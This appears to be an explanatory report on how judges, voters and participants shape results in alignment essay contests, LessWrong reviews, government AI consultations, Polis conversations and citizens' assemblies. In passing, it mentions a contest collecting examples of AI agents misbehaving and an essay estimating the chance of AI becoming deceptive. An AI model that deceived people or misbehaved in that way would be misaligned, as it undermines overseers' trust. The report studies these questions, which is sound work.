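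The results depend partly on who does the shortlisting, since judges can't favour entries they never see. Cotton-Barratt announced in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* that the panel would assess only shortlisted entries. At the AI Alignment Awards, four judges handled the first round, and the three best-known judges came in for the second. Neither organiser published a list of the entries eliminated before the final round of judging.

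LessWrong's annual review gives a much better view of the process, because the site publishes counts for every stage. Each year, users pick the best posts from an earlier year. Under the rules set out in *Are we full of bullshit?*, a post needs positive votes from at least two users to reach the discussion phase, and then at least one written review to reach the final vote.

| | Posts from 2023 | Posts from 2024 |
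|---|---|---|
| Published | 6,264 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 662 | 671 |
| Reviewed, with a positive vote total | 209 | 196 |
| Chosen for display | 50 | 50 |
| People who wrote reviews | 100 | 94 |
| People who voted | 408 | 363 |
| People who cast six or more votes | 161 | 135 |

The figures come from *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. The number of posts fell at every stage, but the fewest people took part in the review stage, and almost four times as many people voted as wrote reviews. In the latest round, 94 people decided which of 671 nominated posts would get a review, and 475 posts went no further.

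The rule also discourages users from criticising posts they think are overrated, because even a hostile review can send a post to the final vote. One user proposed not counting critical reviews towards the requirement. Under the present rule, posts that only critics care about may never come up for a vote, and voters may see fewer objections than readers have.

Voters also choose what to rate. In the first review, covering posts from 2018, only 59 of 430 eligible users voted, and the typical post received votes from 17 of them. According to the *2018 Review*, a change of 10 to 15 points in a post's score could move it about ten places. One voter spent nearly their whole voting budget on a vote of −30 against a single post, which at that rate would push it down by twenty places or more. The site accidentally listed the posts in a fixed order for half the voting period, and the first 15 or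 so attracted 15% to 30% more voters than the others.

The site now multiplies each person's votes according to the points they have earned from other users, by as much as 14 for a few people. This gives more say to users whose writing has been popular, but it makes the effective number of judges smaller than the number of voters.

### Who judges

The LessWrong review of posts from 2020 allows a rare comparison of judges, because the organisers counted the votes of all users and those of established users separately. The two top tens contained the same posts, except that the tenth and eleventh swapped places. But all voters together strongly preferred a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid, while the established users' top choice was a report on when transformative AI might arrive. The two lists were bound to be similar, since the votes of established users were included in both.

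In the wisdom and philosophy competition, one of five judges withdrew because of timing. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that the remaining four agreed more on which four entries were best than on how to rank them. The organisers therefore dropped the planned first prize of $10,000 and divided $20,000 among the four winners according to the judges' average views, in shares from $7,000 to $3,000. This was a sensible response to disagreement, but without scores, outsiders cannot tell whether the missing judge could have changed the list of winners.

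Judges also differ in what they know. One of the four, the philosopher Bradford Saad, had already come across many of a winning essay's interesting ideas in writings from the "Rationalist" community around LessWrong. He suspected that he would have greatly overestimated the essay's originality if, like many academic philosophers, he had never read those writings. Another judge observed that nearly all the essay's examples came from LessWrong. A panel with no members from that community might have placed the essay higher because it would have seemed more original, or lower because it engaged so little with academic philosophy.

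Its author, Thane Ruthenis, had also won $11,000 in the AI Alignment Awards the year before, from a panel with no judges in common. The two panels may have recognised the same talent or shared the same taste. Quintin Pope's essay against using human evolution to predict how AI will behave won one of Open Philanthropy's two $50,000 first prizes but came 127th of the 214 posts in LessWrong's final ranking for 2023. That still put it in the top 2 or 3% of the year's posts, and unlike Open Philanthropy's judges, the voters were comparing it with posts on every subject.

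### Shared views

When organisers, judges and entrants come from the same circle, the judges tend to err in the same direction, so adding more judges does not cancel their errors. If each judge's score is off by about 2 points because of personal quirks and by 1 point because all the judges favour familiar ideas, averaging sixteen judges cuts the typical error from quirks to half a point but leaves the shared 1-point error unchanged.

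The AI Alignment Awards had some of these links. The contest's two problems came from papers whose lead authors, Lauro Langosco and Nate Soares, were also judges. The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley, who proved more general versions of theorems from Soares's paper. When the organisers announced the contest, one researcher complained that two of the judges belonged to an insular group that believed alignment needed a scientific revolution, and wondered how less radical proposals would fare. An academic warned that the panel would look strange to mainstream machine learning researchers.

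The organisers replied that they had chosen the judges for their expertise, and that few other people had thought seriously about the two problems. This is a good reply in some respects, since a mathematics examiner need not represent the public, and a person who has worked on a problem for years is more likely to spot an old idea or a fatal flaw. Other people can also check Thornley's theorems, whatever Soares thinks of them. The reply is weaker when judges must decide which unfinished idea is "promising", since that depends on a view of how the field will develop.

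Judges who share a view do not always reward entries that agree with it. Several of Open Philanthropy's winners argued that its concerns were exaggerated, including one essay that put the chance of AI becoming deceptive by default below 1%. The foundation also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose superforecasters were far less worried about AI than its experts. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

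### Two committees, the same papers

The best measurements of how much the winners would change with different judges come from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how its organisers sent 166 submissions to two independent committees in 2014. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Most submissions were rejected by both, but of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 57%. If the committees had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 77%.

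Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report a larger repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* In 2021 two committees reviewed 882 papers and disagreed about 23% of them. About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the review. They also concluded that accepting a smaller share of papers would make the choice more arbitrary.

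Alignment competitions are more selective than NeurIPS, which accepted just over a fifth of the papers in these experiments. Open Philanthropy rewarded 4% of its entries, and the AI Alignment Awards gave final prizes to 6%. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, rewarded nine of 295 entries (3%) in a contest for reproducible examples of AI agents misbehaving.

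In a simple model where two panels' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, panels that each accept 22.5% of entries agree on about 46% of their choices, close to the NeurIPS results. If each panel rewards only 5% of entries, they share about a quarter of their winners, which is one or two in a contest with six prizes.

Competition panels might do better than this, because their judges discuss the entries, often know the problem well, and may receive many weak entries that any panel would reject. Cortes and Lawrence found that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers, but that their scores for accepted papers had no relationship with later citations.

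The NeurIPS experiments also understate the effect of preferences shared by the whole pool of reviewers. Both committees came from that pool, so these preferences affected both decisions. Two alignment panels from the same circle could likewise agree on every winner because their members share preferences.

### Judging ideas before anyone tries them

NeurIPS reviewers judge finished research, but many competition judges must assess proposals. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated those ideas and an AI system's without knowing which were which. The raters found the AI's ideas more novel than the researchers'.

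The raters did not agree much with one another. When they were split into two groups, the groups agreed 56% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 agreed 66% of the time. Judging an idea from a written proposal seems to be harder than judging a finished paper.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each expert spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, and 58 other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, which eliminated the AI's earlier advantage. A fairly large panel of experts judging blind can therefore still prefer the ideas that turn out worse in practice.

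### What outsiders can check

The alignment competitions have published little that shows how far their results depended on the judges. They report the number of entries and usually the judges' names, but not how many judges read each entry, how they scored it or which entries came close to winning. LessWrong, by contrast, publishes enough about its votes for users to compare groups of voters and recalculate the ranking.

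Chance can play a large role even in a contest with a scoring rubric. EA Berkeley, a student group, ran a contest for clear explanations of alignment research in which two of five judges scored each entry. If the group assigned judges at random, any two entries had a 30% chance of sharing no judge, so one could lose because its judges were stricter. Statistical methods can correct for part of this.

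Organisers could measure the effect of the judges with fairly little effort. If they published each judge's scores without names, anyone could recalculate the results with one judge left out at a time and see whether the winners changed. To detect a preference shared by the whole panel, the organisers would need a second panel from outside their circle. It could read all the shortlisted entries and a random sample of the rejected ones, which would also show whether the shortlisting had discarded anything good.

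## Do open government consultations on AI show what the public thinks?

A government that runs an open consultation publishes its questions, sets a deadline and accepts answers from anyone. Officials use consultations to collect arguments, evidence and objections before they change a policy. They don't need a representative group for that and don't try to recruit one, so an open consultation has no sampling frame or response rate.

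When officials or analysts publish the share of consultation respondents who held each view, headlines often wrongly present it as the share of the public. Britain, the United States and Canada have each run a consultation on AI since late 2024. Each drew between 10,000 and 12,000 responses, and each time somebody reported the result as national opinion.

### Britain: 88% for one option

Companies train AI systems on huge numbers of books, songs, pictures and articles. In Britain they generally need the copyright owner's permission to copy these works. Between 17 December 2024 and 25 February 2025, the government consulted on whether to change this rule. It preferred a new exception (option 3) that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out.

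The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave the results from the online form, which 10,112 people and organisations filled in. Three months later, the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences that officials could find in 1,410 emails.

| Option | Online form only | Form and emails |
|---|---|---|
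| 1. Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 3. Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |
| 2. Broad exception without an opt-out | 0.5% | very few |

Adding the emails cut support for option 1 by seven points. If the second column covers all 11,520 responses, only about three in ten emails backed option 1, and about the same share backed option 0. Many of the others probably stated no preference. The difference is smaller than it looks, because many supporters of option 1 wanted to keep the present law and enforce it better.

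Most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, including many individual artists and performers. Fewer came from technology companies, most of which favoured option 3 or 2. The government acknowledged that the distribution "partly reflects" the large turnout of creators.

TechRadar's *The UK government gets it spectacularly wrong on AI* reported in its headline that just 3% of "the public" agreed with the government, but that 3% was about 300 responses to an online form. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who campaigned against the exception, accurately referred to "respondents" rather than the public when he told the music trade publication CMU (2025) that they overwhelmingly supported payment.

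In March 2026 the government dropped its preferred option, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI. It also found "no consensus" on how to meet its aims, although 81% of responses backed one option. This finding makes sense if officials were weighing the arguments of opposed groups rather than counting responses.

### Campaigns and templates

In *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes a well-coordinated campaign by copyright owners. Fortune (2025) reported that on the day the consultation closed, all of Britain's major newspapers carried identical protest covers, and musicians including Kate Bush released an album of recordings of empty studios.

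Organisations also distributed template letters and ready-made answers to the form. More than 3,000 responses used them, and officials recorded each as a separate response. Even if all 3,000 came through the online form and backed option 1, excluding them would only lower support for that option from 88% to 83% (about 5,900 of 7,100).

Deleting template letters would be unfair, because people who send them usually agree with them. The bias arises because only one side received help. The British form had at least 44 questions, many of them about legal details. A large company can assign a lawyer to answer them, and an illustrator can copy answers from a union or trade association. A person who thinks AI training is mostly harmless gets no template and has little reason to spend an evening on the form.

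### The consultation beside a poll

*UK Compass* (2026), by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, contains the closest match among opinion polls. It uses answers YouGov collected from British adults in December 2025. The pollsters weighted the sample by age, gender, region, ethnicity and education. YouGov's panel members are also volunteers, but they did not join to give their views on AI and copyright.

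The poll asked people whether to restrict the use of copyrighted and public data for AI training or allow access so that Britain stays competitive. In the consultation, options 0 and 1 keep the requirement for permission, while options 2 and 3 relax it.

| | Consultation (online form) | Poll, all answers | Poll, strong preferences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict use or require permission | 95% | 70% | 36% |
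| Allow access | 3.5% | 17% | 3% |
| No preference | 1.5% | 14% | – |
| Restrictive answers for each permissive one | 27 | 4 | 12 |

The same side has the majority in both the consultation and the poll. But support for the restrictive side is 25 points higher in the consultation (18 points if only option 1 counts), and support for the other side is 13.5 points lower. People without a preference rarely fill in consultation forms, and leaving them out of both results reduces the 25-point gap by about nine points.

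If the poll were exactly right and the two questions were equivalent, people on the restrictive side would have been about 6.6 times as likely to respond as people on the permissive side, and the 10,112 online responses would have an effective sample size of about three (0.7 × 0.3 / 0.25² = 3.4).

However, the questions were not equivalent, and wording matters a great deal here. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade body, commissioned a British poll that asked about letting AI models learn from "publicly available online content" such as websites, news articles and images. Supporters led opponents by 14 points, according to CCIA's *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform* (2026), whereas the restrictive side led by 53 points in *UK Compass*. This 67-point gap between the two polls is larger than the 38.5-point gap between *UK Compass* and the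 consultation, where the lead was 91.5 points. The polls also had different pollsters and dates, but neither difference is likely to explain most of the gap between them.

So wording could in principle account for the whole difference between the consultation and the poll, but it probably doesn't, because the government itself reported a lopsided turnout. Nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from wording and how much from turnout, because none of these pollsters offered the consultation's four options.

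Other polls also favour creators, but by less than the consultation did. The trade magazine InPublishing reports that in a YouGov poll commissioned by the publisher Cambridge University Press & Assessment, 67% said AI companies should pay for the content they use and 9% said they should not. YouGov has also asked when AI companies should be allowed to collect material from publishers and artists automatically. In YouGov's *Under what circumstances should AI companies be allowed to ‘scrape’ content* (2024), from two months before the consultation opened, the most popular answer got 44%. When YouGov (2026) asked again in March, after a year of campaigning, the most popular answer again got 44%.

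### America: individuals and organisations

In early 2025 the White House's science and technology office invited companies, universities, state and local governments and any other interested parties to comment on an AI Action Plan that would set out the administration's priorities. The comment period closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. The White House (2025) announced the result under the headline "American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments".

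The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, used AI to sort the comments. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that 9,313 came from individuals, about 40% of whom were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. About 95% of the individual comments were about copyright, and many focused on the effects on artists. More than 90% were extremely short and negative, and made no substantive proposal.

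The 721 comments from organisations were quite different. IFP extracted 4,784 separate recommendations, apparently from these comments alone, and 1,129 of them (24%) concerned infrastructure such as power supply and data centres. Other leading topics were standards and regulation, data, and intellectual property.

Counting each comment once, at least 88% were about copyright, a figure that assumes no organisation mentioned it. In the organisations' submissions, copyright was one concern among many. Despite its title, *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, examined submissions from companies, investors, universities and civil society groups.

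Counting every response equally can also hide a disagreement between sectors. Suppose 900 creators and 100 technology firms answer a consultation, and 95% of the creators but only 20% of the firms want compulsory licences. Support is 87.5% if each response counts once and 57.5% if each sector counts equally. Counting each response once also gives an association that speaks for hundreds of firms the same weight as a single template letter. Neither figure estimates public opinion, because most people are not artists or AI developers.

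Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented raised copyright, yet the AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention it, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The plan also omits a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, both of which organisations frequently requested. The government celebrated the volume of comments, so it is fair to criticise these omissions. But they don't prove that the plan defied public opinion, since the comments can't show what most Americans thought.

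### Canada: a 30-day sprint

Canada's innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), consulted on a new AI strategy from 1 to 31 October 2025. It asked 26 questions, on topics from research talent to national security. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers, an average of fewer than six answers per person. The average question therefore received about 2,500 answers, all from participants who chose to answer it. Some participants probably cared about only one topic, and others may have given up on a long form.

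The ministry knows little about who took part. Most participants (83%) answered as individuals and 17% for organisations, but only 1,860 people named the sector they worked in. Of these, 645 (35%) chose information technology, so fewer than 6% of all participants are known to work in it. ISED's short web version, *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, gives the 35% beside the total of more than 11,000 Canadians without noting that it describes only 1,860 of them. Of the 3,132 participants who gave a location for their organisation, 7.6% were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live.

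Scassa argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. Small businesses, civil society groups and people with heavy workloads struggle to respond within a month. The ministry called the consultation the largest in its history, but its size does not resolve Scassa's objection, which is about the mix of participants.

### Who sorts the answers

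Written answers are hard to count because somebody has to decide what each one means. Britain promised that people would read every response without using AI. About 80 officials did so, averaging some 144 responses each, and the first percentages appeared almost ten months after the consultation closed. Canada used four commercial language models to identify themes, and human reviewers then checked and refined the results. Its summary came out after about three months.

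ISED described its method as "unbiased", but even perfect sorting would show only the views of the people who replied. The British officials read their responses carefully, but that did not make the respondents any more typical of the country. Sorting can also add errors, because it reduces thousands of views to a few sentences.

*Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, points out that, according to the summary, respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract AI talent, but readers can't tell who they were or how many. In BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, a critic says the ministry took some of the summary's text directly from the models' output.

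The site later searched the answers for keywords and concluded in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* that Canadians care about ethical harms roughly as much as about economic growth. A keyword count shows which topics people wrote about, but it is easy to mistake from it whether they were for or against them. The headline also used the phrase "a divided public", although the data came from volunteers.

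The ministry used the same models to summarize 32 reports from its 28-member expert task force, and in this case outsiders could compare the summary with the originals. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) found that some experts wanted AI regulation quickly while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and harm Canadian firms. The official summary presented trust in AI as an agreed goal and largely left out this dispute, so people who read only the summary would have missed it. Geist relied partly on chatbot summaries, so his comparison does not cleanly test AI against human reading. Officials may also have softened the text for political reasons.

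### Should people who care more count for more?

A poll gives the same weight to an illustrator who may lose her income and to someone who first thought about the issue when the pollster asked. Defenders of consultations can argue that this is a defect, because the effort of responding shows how much people care, and those most affected by a law deserve more influence over it.

The *UK Compass* figures partly support this. The restrictive side outnumbered the other by 4 to 1 among poll respondents with a preference, 12 to 1 among those with a strong preference, and 27 to 1 in the consultation. Strength of feeling therefore explains a large part of the skew. The poll also suggests why consultations on AI tend to attract critics. Over half of the people in two of the groups most worried about AI had signed a petition in the past year, while 45% of the most pro-innovation group had taken no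 political action.

But whether people respond also depends on their free time, their confidence with official forms and whether an organisation asked them to. A freelance photographer with two jobs may care a great deal and still miss the deadline. A poll can measure strength of feeling directly by asking about it, as this one did.

If affected people should count for more, someone also has to decide who is affected. Creators know what they could lose from AI training. The possible gains are spread thinly among patients, small businesses and other future users, most of whom would never think to answer a copyright consultation. The British government conceded that the AI users who replied may not reflect all the sectors where people use AI. Giving creators extra weight may well be right, but ministers should defend that choice openly rather than let it depend on who happened to reply.

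### What officials can conclude

One good response is enough to show that a proposal has a flaw. Creators told the British government that individuals could not realistically opt out for every copy of their work. Others asked what would happen if one co-author opted out and another did not. OpenAI warned that developers might have to recheck their data before every new training run.

The responses also included reasons for rejecting the government's compromise, which the 3% figure does not show. Creators opposed the opt-out because they expected too few people to manage it, while several AI developers opposed it because they expected so many opt-outs that the exception would be nearly useless. Officials could learn this without knowing what the average voter thought.

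A consultation can also show which organised groups will resist a policy and how they will argue, but not what share of the country agrees with them or which topic matters most to the public. To measure those, a government could put the same questions and answer options to a representative sample while the consultation is open.

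## Do online voting platforms and citizens' assemblies reach a fairer cross-section?

Citizens' assemblies that pick members by lottery reach a better mix of ages, sexes and regions than open consultations, because their organisers set quotas for these traits. Online voting platforms reach whoever the organiser manages to attract. Neither guarantees a group with an ordinary level of interest in AI, and figures from Taiwan, the best-documented case, suggest that its assembly members were not typical in this respect.

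### How Polis works

Polis is an open-source website on which large groups of people vote on one another's opinions. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the process in their paper *Polis*. An organiser posts a question, usually with a few opening statements. Each participant sees one statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. Participants can also submit short statements for others to vote on, though moderators can reject them. Nobody can reply to a statement, which makes it harder to drag the conversation off topic.

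The software records the votes in a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then places people on a two-dimensional map, where those who voted alike are close together, and divides them into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.

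Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who cast few votes towards the middle of the map. To offset this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C* / *C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is therefore moved twice as far from the centre. The software also leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, a cut-off that Small and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary.

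### Who writes and who keeps voting

The best-known Polis conversation took place in 2015, when the civic project vTaiwan asked whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan. Organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and other interested groups, and bought Facebook advertisements to reach people of both sexes and from different regions. Nearly 2,000 people took part, but only about 100 of them (5%) wrote statements. Moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements, leaving 98 statements. The software excluded almost four in ten participants because they had cast fewer than seven votes, so 1,238 people remained in the analysis.

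The organisers stopped recruiting when they had about as many people as an opinion poll. But the two largest vaccine surveys had many times more people, and their estimates were still far off.

In a range of Polis conversations, often up to a third of voters respond to only one statement, frequently their own, while a few vote on hundreds, according to *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025). Someone who posts an idea and leaves therefore adds to the list of statements but has no part in forming the opinion groups.

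Late statements get fewer votes because people who have already left never see them. Polis now favours new statements to make up for this. It picks the next statement at random, with a probability proportional to

[P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 2^(3 − *N*/5))]²

where *N* is the number of votes the statement has received so far and *E* measures how strongly it separates people on the map. The last factor is 9 for a statement with no votes, which after squaring gives it 81 times the weight it would have on the strength of the other factors alone. After 15 votes the boost is down to 4, and after 30 it is about 1.3. This helps a statement posted halfway through, but not one posted after most people have gone. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements still collect more votes.

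Polis is less likely to show a statement when more voters pass on it, which may put technical statements at a disadvantage. If 40% of voters pass on a statement about AI safety testing and 10% pass on one about jobs, the first is less than half as likely to come up next, other things being equal (0.6² / 0.9² = 0.44). *Comment Routing*, by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, mentions a debate about whether voters pass on expert opinions because of their technical language.

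### Agreement across groups

Polis ranks statements by how far all the opinion groups support them. For each group it calculates

(agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all groups together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the 1 and the 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a group has voted, and steady it when only a few have.

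Suppose 98 people in group A and 48 in group B vote on two statements:

| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90 | 24 | 78% | 91/100 × 25/50 = 0.455 |
| Statement 2 | 69 | 34 | 71% | 70/100 × 35/50 = 0.49 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but statement 2 ranks higher because most of both groups accept it.

The score also gives some protection against uneven drop-out. If half of group B leaves, and those who leave have the same views as those who stay, overall support for statement 1 rises from 78% to 84%, but the Polis scores hardly change (0.455 and 0.485). That is an advantage over the simple average in the British newborn-care study, which gave doctors more weight as parents dropped out.

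The protection fails when a group is absent. If nobody from group B had joined, the software would have split group A into smaller groups, and statement 1 would probably have ranked first.

The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If 80% of every group agrees with a statement, the statement scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. A vTaiwan conversation on AI regulation produced five groups, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), so its scores are not comparable with those of a two-group conversation.

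The same paper describes a vTaiwan exercise from December 2024 in which 104 people voted on Polis and 44 self-selected participants attended a workshop in Taipei. The organisers used the online results to guide the workshop, although they ran the two stages independently.

### The public constitution

Polis can be used with any recruitment method. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used it with a quota sample of Americans, whom they asked to propose rules for an AI chatbot. Anthropic called the result a public constitution and trained a model on it.

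For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could write one. This reduced duplicates and nonsense and kept people from posting an idea and leaving, but it also shut out ideas from anyone unwilling to cast 30 votes.

The participants wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. They cast 38,252 votes, an average of 38 each, so the average participant voted on about a seventh of the 275 statements. The paper gives 34 votes per person, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement. The two opinion groups had 708 and 386 members, 92 more in total than the 1,002 participants, so either a count must be wrong or the group and participant totals must cover different sets of people.

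To choose principles, the team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723 and the median score of all statements was 0.70, so many statements must have been close to the cutoff. A statement with 90% agreement in one group needed just over 80% in the other to qualify. A small change in who voted could therefore have added or removed a principle.

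A late statement could also fail for lack of votes. Under the standard Polis formula, a statement that everyone liked would have passed the 0.723 threshold with five votes from each of the two groups, but with four from each it would have scored (5/6)² = 0.69.

The more serious problem is a screening question. The team balanced the sample on four traits but excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But if the other 42% would all have been screened out, and if their support for some principle was 20 points lower, the sample would overstate support by 8.4 points. The actual bias may be smaller, because the excluded share had probably shrunk by the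 time of the exercise, and views on whether a chatbot should be honest may not depend much on having heard of one.

### OpenAI's reviewers

In a later exercise, OpenAI asked people to judge chatbot answers rather than write rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 participants in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes proposed in response to the disagreements.

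Participants had to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI acknowledges that this and other criteria introduced selection bias. A person in Japan or Chile who reads English well has probably had more education and more contact with American culture than most people there. The disagreements were concentrated in politics, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience, where culture plausibly matters, so agreement might have been lower without the language requirement.

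OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants could not add new subjects, and the 80% figure measures agreement only on the questions the company asked.

The organisers published very different amounts of information about who was invited and who accepted. The table includes Taiwan's 2024 assembly on AI and false information. A dash means the organiser's main account gives no figure.

| Exercise | Invited | Willing | Selected | Active |
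|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | – | – | 1,002 | 1,002, casting 38,252 votes |
| Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | 200,000 | 1,760 | at least 400 planned | 447 attended, 436 completed both surveys |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about 1,000 | about 1,000, with 5 to 20 prompts each |

### Choosing an assembly by lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually hold two lotteries. They first invite thousands of people picked at random. Only a fraction accept, and graduates are more likely to accept than others. The organisers then draw the members from these volunteers, using quotas for traits such as age, sex, education and region.

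Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of being selected. If 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel that needs five of each, a graduate has a 6% chance of a place and a non-graduate has a 25% chance. With six or seven overlapping quotas, the chances become hard to control, and the older selection software just added people one at a time while trying not to break a quota.

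Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found that an older selection program gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen in nine of the ten assemblies they examined. In one assembly, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%, but the program gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03% or less.

Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, starts with a few panels that meet every quota. It gives each panel a probability that makes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. It keeps adding valid panels and recalculating until no other panel would improve the result, then draws one panel at random using the final probabilities. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, the lowest chance rose to 2.6%. By June 2021 one British organisation had used LEXIMIN to select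 more than 40 panels.

This makes the second lottery fair to the volunteers, but most people who were invited never volunteered. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tried to correct for that in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*. They used survey data on the general population to estimate how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation, then adjusted the draw to bring everyone's overall chance of serving closer to equal. The estimates depend on recorded traits, so two women of the same age, education and region get the same estimate even if one is fascinated by AI and the other finds it boring.

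### Replacing members who drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members don't turn up. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) compares drop-out rates in 22 Canadian and three American assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out more often. Assos and colleagues think illness, childcare and last-minute work are likely causes, since people with less money find these harder to overcome.

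Organisers usually prepare for absences by keeping alternates, spare volunteers who can step in. Some pick a complete duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day, while others invite extra people from groups whose members they expect to drop out. They have to choose these people before they know who will be missing.

Assos and colleagues choose alternates by calculation rather than guesswork. They use past assemblies to estimate each panel member's probability of dropping out, simulate 300 possible sets of drop-outs, and pick the alternates who would, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas. If the estimated probabilities were right, a pool of alternates half the size of the panel would work as well as having every unused volunteer on call.

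The results for real drop-outs were less clear. No method did best in all three American assemblies, and the estimates were accurate in only one of them. But a version that gave every member the same drop-out probability still did better than the usual methods overall, so organisers without good records could benefit too. The calculation assumes that members drop out independently, which would not hold during a train strike or a snowstorm.

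*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) instead proposes selecting a panel that should stay balanced after some members leave, without separate alternates. With either method, the replacements or extra members are also volunteers, so they can restore the number of young people or non-graduates but do not bring in people who ignored the invitation.

### Taiwan's text-message lottery

Taiwan's assembly shows how skewed a group of participants can remain despite quotas. In March 2024 its organisers used a government text-messaging service to invite 200,000 random phone numbers to an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI against false information. They received 1,760 valid responses, or 0.9%, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers selected participants by gender, age and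 place of residence, and planned to recruit about 50 more people from the digital industry through companies and online networks. In total, 447 people attended, and Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024) reports that 436 stayed throughout and completed the surveys before and after.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, said that the 447 mirrored the population in gender, education, place of residence, occupation and so on. The ministry's own figures contradict this for education and occupation. Only 11.7% of participants had no college education, far below the share among Taiwanese adults. The organisers wanted about half the group to need a computer or the internet at work, because 53.6% of Taiwanese employees do, but 92.7% of the 436 participants did.

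The organisers weighted the answers by gender, age and region, which does not correct for either skew. If people who need a computer at work were 20 points more likely than others to support a proposal, their over-representation would inflate support by about 7.8 points (0.391 × 20). Without that inflation, support for the proposal that platforms should use technology to detect AI-generated content would fall from 89% to about 81%. Final support for making platforms disclose their algorithms would fall from 55.6% to 47.8%, losing its majority.

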